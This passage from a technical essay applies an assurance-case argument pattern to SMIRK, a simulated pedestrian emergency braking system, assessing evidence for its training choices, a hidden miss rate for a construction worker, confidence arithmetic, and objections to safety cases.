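In AMLAS, G2.2 is the claim that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues place two assurance claim points beside it. The claim point on the data leads to the Stage 3 argument, under G3.1, and the one on the model leads to the Stage 4 argument, under G4.1. Goal O fits best at the claim point on the model, next to G4.1, because it gives a reason to trust the process that produced the model.

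Developers can reuse much of what they have already written:

- O1 and O2 can refer to G2.3, the claim that the ML safety requirements are valid. O1 also needs the system safety case, because AMLAS only assumes that the system requirements are correct.
- O3 can refer to G3.1, but has to add an argument about the weights.
- O4 is new. Its evidence could go in the model development log, which supports G4.7.
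- O5 can use the verification results under G5.1, but needs results from more than one training run.

A claim point also makes clear what a failure would mean. If O4 is false, the detector has still passed its tests, and those results still support G2.2, but the developers lose a reason to expect good behaviour beyond the tests.

Paterson and colleagues note that each item of context in the scoping argument may also need a confidence argument, which they leave out of the diagram for clarity. The same would apply to Goal O, because a wrong description of the ODD would undermine every link.

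### Filling it in for SMIRK

SMIRK, a simulated emergency braking system for pedestrians, is a good test of the pattern because its developers published the requirements, data and results. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, then checks whether the image resembles the training data. The car brakes only if the first network reports a pedestrian, the anomaly detector accepts the image and the detection passes a few simple plausibility checks. The operational design domain (ODD) is a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. The developers warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

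They set out to show that one model meets its requirements, so it would be unfair to fault them for gaps in the table. The table rates how well their published evidence would support Goal O.

| Sub-claim | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| O1: intent to requirement | Hazard workshop and formal inspection of the requirements | Partly supported |
| O2: requirement to metric | Feasibility study and system tests | Partly supported |
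| O3: labels | Pedestrian positions exported from the simulator | Supported |
| O3: weights | Scripted coverage of distance, angle and speed | Partly supported |
| O4: metric to loss | None beyond the use of a default | Only assumed |
| O5: loss to trained behaviour | Independent tests of one trained model | Partly supported |

During the inspection for O1, reviewers noticed that the requirements did not cover people of different sizes and appearances, and the developers added both. They also checked the four-second limit against braking distances. The requirements still don't cover people lying on the road, although the ODD description doesn't clearly rule them out.

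For O2, the developers took their 93% accuracy threshold from the unexplained example in AMLAS, and validated it with a feasibility study and later with system tests. A feasibility study can show that a detector can reach 93%, but not that 93% is safe enough. The system tests used a detector that found about 96% of pedestrians before the anomaly check, so they provide little evidence about the safety of one that only just reaches 93%.

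Another metric changed between the requirement and the test. The written requirement is that in 99% of five-frame sequences, the detector misses a pedestrian in at most one frame. The results tables allow 3% of sequences to have more than one miss, instead of 1%. With the anomaly detector switched on, 2.3% of sequences in the verification data had more than one miss, which is within the tables' limit but exceeds the written limit. One of the figures may be a typing error, but the case can't support O2 until somebody decides which is right.

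For O3, the labels are the strongest part of the case, since the simulator records where it drew each pedestrian. The weights are harder to defend. The developers compared the mix of people in their data with Swedish accident statistics and chose 12.5% children, 50% men and 37.5% women. But that mix describes the whole data set, including the test images. The development images, from which the detector learned, show only two men and one woman, so children have no weight in the objective.

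The developers deliberately used different figures in each set, which makes the tests much more demanding. The detector passed for children, missing only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. This is good evidence for O5, at least for simulated children, but it doesn't show that the weights suited the requirements.

The objective also contained few examples of objects other than pedestrians. Only 0.23% of the development images showed one, always a cylinder. On its own, the detector produced false alarms in 0.21% of verification images within 80 metres, just over twice the 0.1% limit. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* warns that simulated data particularly limit the validity of such negative examples.

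For O4, nobody appears to have checked whether another loss would produce fewer misses or false alarms. The default loss may well be a good choice. It is a form of log loss, so it is calibrated, but for the case where misses and false alarms count equally. SMIRK's requirements, however, allow misses in up to 7% of cases and false alarms in only 0.1% of images.

### A group that the overall miss rate hides

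The anomaly detector cut false alarms to 0.015%, but it also made SMIRK reject some real pedestrians, which raised the miss rate within 50 metres from 0.18% to 3.2%. The new miss rate is still below the 7% limit, and the independent verification team concluded that the system met all its requirements.

The published tables imply that a construction worker accounts for nearly all of the extra misses caused by adding the anomaly detector. There were 2,762 extra misses in the verification images, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them were of men. The worker is the only man in the verification data. If he appears in a third of the roughly 87,000 images of pedestrians within 50 metres, as the scripts suggest, SMIRK misses him in nearly 9% of his images, which is above the limit. The safety case describes children as the most troublesome group and shows that SMIRK meets the requirements for them,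 but it does not report the miss rate for the worker within 50 metres.

The anomaly detector's own objective may explain the problem. The detector compresses and reconstructs each training image, and learns to minimize the squared difference between the original and the reconstruction. That objective does not refer to pedestrians. The detector treats any image it reconstructs badly as an anomaly, and its training images contained no construction workers. Once SMIRK rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object for the rest of the encounter, so these misses cluster on the same person.

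The system tests are some reassurance. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres away. Four of the 25 scenarios included the construction worker, and SMIRK also passed four variants of these with slightly altered numbers. But if it failed in 9% of scenarios with the construction worker, it would still have about a 47% chance of passing all eight.

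This is the pattern's main defeater under O2, in which a model reaches the threshold while failing a group. The developers could answer it by adding examples of workers to the training data of both networks and testing again. They could also exclude roadworks from the ODD, but they would then need to argue that the car never meets a worker elsewhere.

### How a weak link limits confidence

A manager can't tell from ratings such as "partly supported" whether the argument as a whole is good enough. Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, is a more systematic way to assess this. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a claim that an AI system cannot cause serious harm through cyberattacks. Assessors check that the logic is sound, search for defeaters, decide which remaining doubts are tolerable and,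 if useful, estimate a probability for each part of the argument.

If a conclusion needs every part to hold and the parts are independent, assessors multiply the probabilities. They can also add up the doubt in each part and subtract the total from 1, which gives a lower figure but doesn't require independence. Barrett and colleagues found that in a fragment with seven parts, each part needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%.

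Suppose an assessor gives O1, O2, O3 and O5 a confidence of 95% each, and gives O4 only 50% because nobody has tested it. Multiplying gives

$$0.95^4\times 0.5\approx 0.41$$

Subtracting the sum of the doubts from 100% gives 30%. If the developers raised each of the four strong links to 99%, the product would rise only to 48%. If they instead ran an ablation that raised O4 to 90%, the product would rise to 73%. While O4 stays at 50%, more testing of the other links cannot raise the product above 50%.

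These percentages are invented, and real ones would be hard to defend. Barrett and colleagues found the numbers difficult to obtain, though they think estimating them can improve a case. They propose replacing the panel of experts with language models, which makes the estimates easier to reproduce. However, reproducible estimates can still be wrong, particularly if the models share a blind spot.

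Rough numbers are often enough for choosing what to work on next. Barrett and colleagues suggest ranking defeaters by their effect on confidence and on the logic, how likely they are to prove correct, and the effort needed to resolve them. On that basis, SMIRK's loss deserves early attention. Its detector has only about 7.5 million parameters, so training it several times with different losses should take fairly little compute.

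Several independent arguments for the same claim can also increase confidence in it. If a proof and an ablation would each be enough to establish O4, and each has a 70% chance of being sound, there is a 91% chance that at least one is sound. The gain is smaller if both depend on the same images.

Goal O includes a probability, which is easy to confuse with confidence in the goal. "At least 95% of runs produce a good detector" is a claim about training, and an assessor might be 60% confident in it. The same assessor might be 90% confident in the weaker claim that at least 80% of runs do. Developers can choose which claim to argue for, but one that is nearly certain may be too weak to justify using the detector.

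### Updating confidence on the road

A confidence of 50% could mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there isn't any. Subjective logic separates the two by dividing an opinion into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, calculate them from $r$ favourable and $s$ unfavourable observations:

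$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}$$

With no observations, as for O4 in SMIRK, the uncertainty is 1. With 100 observations on each side, belief and disbelief are both about 0.495 and the uncertainty is 0.01. The expected probability is 50% in both cases, but a few experiments would change the first opinion a lot and the second very little.

Herd and Heinemann apply this to a detector of traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. They then add uncertainty by hand because the quality of the test data is in doubt.

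The belief of 0.956 is close to the chance that the detector finds the next cone. It isn't the confidence that the detector is good enough, which depends on the requirement. These results would make compliance almost certain if the detector had to find 90% of cones, but would almost rule it out if it had to find 99%.

During operation, a monitor calculates the share of nearby cones that the detector misses in each frame and records a violation if the share is too high. A period without violations gradually raises confidence in the claim, while a violation moves some belief directly to disbelief. Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from ordinary Bayesian updating because belief would change too slowly if new observations were simply added to a large total. Ten more misses in a row would lower the belief in the cone detector only from 0.956 to 0.952, although they could mean that something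 has just gone badly wrong.

The method works only as well as its monitor. In the demonstration, the simulator supplies the true positions of the cones, but a real car would have to rely on other sensors, which may miss the same objects as the camera. Field data are also relevant mainly to O2 and O5, and to O4 only if developers compare versions of the detector.

### Objections to assurance cases

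Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for supporting evidence and overlook contrary evidence. She would rather analysts try to show that the system is unsafe.

The SMIRK case suggests that good intentions and a separate test team do not remove this risk. The developers had little reason to hide anything and published far more than most companies would, but the case still applies a looser limit than the written requirement and overlooks the group that the anomaly detector rejects most often.

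The usual reply is to make the search for faults part of the method. Every link in the pattern has a defeater that somebody must answer, and Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers whose explicit goal is to find flaws. This adopts much of Leveson's advice within a safety case, but it is only a partial answer because developers who write their own defeaters can choose easy ones. The challengers should therefore be free to add defeaters, and they need to see the results for each group as well as the totals.

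A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody examines. In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the aircraft's recent safety case had missed the key dangers, and that the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

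The choice of a loss can rest on a milder version of the same assumption. A default that has worked in many other detectors seems safe, so nobody asks whether it suits this one. More documents would not necessarily help, because a longer case is harder to read critically, and SMIRK already needed 34 items for one pedestrian on an empty road in good weather. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, easier to understand and focused on risk. Developers should likewise keep Goal O brief, refer to existing evidence for most links and write at length only about O4.

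The hardest objection to answer is that there is little evidence that safety cases or patterns prevent accidents. Studies of patterns often report better or more systematic arguments rather than safer systems. SMIRK's developers evaluated their case through workshops and peer review, which can't show whether it would prevent a collision. Measuring the effect on accidents would take many comparable systems and years of data. Even then, the effect would be hard to isolate, because companies that write careful safety cases may also be more careful in other ways.

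Researchers could feasibly run a smaller experiment by planting known faults in the documents for a detector, such as a loss that ignores false alarms or a training set without children. They could then have some reviewers use the pattern and others work without it, and count the faults each group finds. If reviewers found no more faults with the pattern, developers would have little reason to use it, but finding more would not show that the pattern saves lives.
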